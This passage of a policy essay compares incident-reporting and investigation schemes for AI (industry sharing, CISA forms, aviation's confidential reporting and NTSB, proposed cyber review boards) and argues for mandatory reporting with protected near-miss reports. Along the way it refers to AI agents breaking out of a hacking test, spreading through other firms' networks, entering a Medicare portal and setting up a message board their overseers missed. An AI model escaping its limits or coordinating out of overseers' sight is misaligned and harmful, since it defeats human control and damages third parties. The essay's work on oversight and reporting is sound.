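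The Forum exchanges three types of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, such as methods of attacking models; and capabilities, such as advanced cyber skills. Incidents are not among them. A member could probably report an escaped agent as a capability, but might then describe what the agent can do and omit how staff responded.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used this channel after the warning signs of late May. Anthropic began its search only after the public announcement in July, which suggests that no private warning had prompted it to look earlier. A warning among members would not have reached Hugging Face or Irregular directly, because neither develops the kind of model that qualifies a company to join.

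MITRE's scheme is open to a wider range of organisations. At the scheme's launch in October 2024, MITRE invited organisations to submit incidents and said it would consider submitters for membership. Participants receive anonymised data on incidents elsewhere. The furniture retailer could submit its leak and learn from incidents involving other firms' mail assistants, but it would need to join before an emergency to have those records during one. Non-participants have to rely on MITRE's public catalogue of attacks.

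Voluntary reporting to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is the only scheme in the table designed specifically for control incidents. The reports go one way, as in the Forum's definition of reporting, so a small laboratory would learn what others had reported only if the agencies or the reporting companies chose to release it.

CISA collects reports of ordinary cyber incidents and, in *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, asks every affected organisation to submit them, whether or not a law applies to it. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form. According to MeriTalk, organisations use the form to state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and to describe the adversary's activity with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A common vocabulary should help CISA connect reports from different victims. Hugging Face could have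 used these terms to describe how the agents moved through its network, but they would have been much less useful to OpenAI, which had to explain why agents with no adversary behind them had broken out.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Banking, health care and other industries already have such centres, through which members exchange warnings about attacks. It is unclear whether the AI centre is operating. The government has also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage together. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps to distribute patches. Gold Eagle could take in a report of the unknown flaw through which OpenAI's agents escaped, but it has no obvious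 way to handle reports about the message board the agents set up or the decision to let the test continue.

### Aviation's two channels

People who propose better reporting for AI often cite aviation, which separates confidential reports from accident investigations. A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends too early, without causing a collision, can report the mistake to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details before analysts share the lesson. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, does not use these reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

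The FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, can demand evidence, and publishes the probable cause with recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or order a change, and its conclusions about cause cannot by law be used in lawsuits for damages. The manufacturer and the airline usually supply specialists to the investigation, but the NTSB decides what the evidence shows.

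Confidential reports provide many small warnings from people who would otherwise stay silent, while investigations give a detailed account of a few serious failures, whether or not those involved want to talk. Turri's proposal for a mandatory AI repository with an anonymous channel draws on both approaches.

### Boards for cyber incidents

The US has already tried an accident board for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022 and examined the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It was investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign against US telephone companies, when President Trump dismissed its members on the first day of his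 second term. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that four senators asked for its return in May 2025, after a DHS official had promised to restore it "at the right time".

Members of Congress proposed two successors in 2026. Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September, and Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The table draws on MeriTalk, ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

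| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In DHS; CISA managed and funded it | Independent federal body | Inside CISA |
| Members | 20, from government and industry | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Under membership and conflict-of-interest rules in the bill |
| Access to evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas | Under rules in the bill |
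| Choice of cases | Critics found it unclear | Major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Set criteria and a majority vote |
| Power to punish | None | None; it would not be a regulator | None; it would not assign liability |

The old board had no subpoena power, but it still got Microsoft to correct a false explanation of an intrusion. According to the board's 2024 report, Microsoft published a likely root cause, told the board two months later that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it only after four more months and repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had chosen to cooperate, however, and an AI laboratory facing lawsuits might not.

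The board's membership caused a different problem. Security experts from industry know how systems fail, but they may work for the company under investigation or for its competitor. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board permanent, with outside members serving two-year terms in a personal capacity rather than representing their employers. That is a weak safeguard if they still work for those employers. Five full-time, Senate-confirmed members would be more independent, but they would have to hire people who understand AI agents.

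Markey's board would also be better placed to investigate the government. CISA lost time after its own cloud keys leaked in 2026, and a board inside CISA would struggle to examine that case credibly.

For AI incidents, the greatest advantage of Markey's bill is that investigators could question the people involved as well as examine the agents. SC Media reports critics' concern that AI companies largely investigate their own break-ins despite a conflict of interest. METR's independent review did not cover OpenAI's response. A board with subpoena power could question the on-call staff who let the June test continue and find out why the leaders of the July response had not heard about the message board.

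The bill would create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, run by the same board that conducts investigations with subpoenas. Aviation keeps these jobs in separate organisations. An engineer might hesitate to confide in a board that could later summon her manager, even if it cannot punish anyone. The bill's sponsors could fix this weakness by having a separate organisation receive the near-miss reports and pass only anonymised lessons to the board.

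### How far the aviation model fits AI

The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. Tamper-resistant logs of AI agents' actions and reasoning would serve the same purpose, but US agencies only recommend them. A requirement to keep such logs during risky tests would be one of the easier aviation rules to copy, and investigators could do little without the logs.

Other parts of the NTSB model fit AI less well. The NTSB rarely has to discover accidents, because crashes are hard to miss. Break-ins by AI agents can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's did, so an AI investigation board would depend on laboratories' monitoring and on reporting duties to find cases.

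An aircraft design may also stay in service for decades, so a recommendation that takes a year or two can still protect thousands of similar planes. By contrast, OpenAI had shut down the family of models mainly responsible for the break-in by the end of July. A finding about how those models reasoned might not apply to any model still in use by the time a board finished its report, although findings about credentials, alerts and the authority to stop a test would stay useful longer. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month. An AI board would need to do the same, and to label conclusions that hold only for a particular model.

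Evidence is also harder to secure after an AI incident than after a crash. Crash investigators can take charge of the wreckage and the recorders, but an AI developer usually keeps the weights, transcripts and test environment on its own computers and may alter or delete them before anyone outside knows what happened. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an emergency order would require a company to preserve its weights and telemetry, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. That requirement would apply only after the government issued an order, but a duty to preserve evidence should begin when the company detects the incident.

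A subpoena also does not give investigators the means to analyse the evidence they obtain. METR's reviewers relied on free access to OpenAI's models. A public board would need its own computing budget and models from other developers. It would also need technical records that cloud providers and other suppliers may control, as ExecutiveGov notes.

The NTSB relies on manufacturers' specialists, so some dependence on the developer is acceptable. But the NTSB can check what those specialists say with its own engineers and laboratories, which a new AI board would not have at first.

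Confidential reports would be harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation because far fewer people and companies could have filed them. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can usually conceal who filed a report by removing the name, date and flight number. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A report of agents escaping from a hacking test through a software service would identify OpenAI even with the company's name removed, and perhaps also the engineer who wrote the report. An AI scheme may have to hold reports until it can combine several, or describe the hazard without the details of the incident, which would make its publications slower and less useful.

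The incentive to report would also have to change. A pilot who files a report gains protection against the FAA suspending their licence. An AI engineer has no such licence and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so the equivalent would be protection from retaliation and a rule against using the report in court.

Aviation also has rules for investigations that involve more than one country, an issue the US bills leave open. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built it may take part. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the victim was in Australia and most of the evidence about the agent was in the US. No similar agreement establishes which government should lead or what the two must share.

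### Compulsion and candour

In July 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Trahan wrote that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reports. She had good reason, since Google avoided some of the political pressure its competitors faced that summer by disclosing later than they did. A common deadline would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing first.

The objection to mandatory reporting is that people may write less, investigate less or look less carefully in the first place. In its NIST presentation, the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against exchange schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If every frank message to a competitor might start a reporting deadline, lawyers would want to approve each one. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in light duties,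 but its warning about exchange schemes is sound. Its warning about deadlines is less persuasive if regulators ask for basic facts at once and the cause later, as the European Commission does.

Liability could discourage candid reporting more than any deadline. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A prosecutor could use a voluntary near-miss report to show that the developer knew, so a company that saw an agent probe its network limits might fix the problem without reporting it.

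Hawley would presumably reply that fear of liability makes companies build safer agents, and he is probably right about some of them. A law could keep that pressure and still protect reports. Under CIRCIA, a company's report cannot be used as evidence against it in court, though investigators can still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. SC Media's commentary proposes that these protections follow a report from one agency to the next. Similar protection for near-miss reports would still leave a reckless developer liable for the harm its agent caused, but its warning to others would not become the easiest evidence against it.

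Hawley also opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies cooperate, because he fears they would collude. That concern is reasonable for agreements on prices or release dates. The risk would be much lower if the exemption covered only security warnings and a government agency could see what the companies exchange.

We have little direct evidence on how AI companies would behave if they had to report incidents, because SB 53 is less than a year old and its first public summary is not due until 2027. US aviation suggests that mandatory reporting and candour can coexist to some extent, since operators must notify the NTSB of accidents while pilots report lesser mistakes in confidence. A sensible division for AI would require a short report whenever an agent breaks out of its limits or enters someone else's systems, and protect voluntary reports of failed attempts, although laboratories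 could report only the attempts they noticed.
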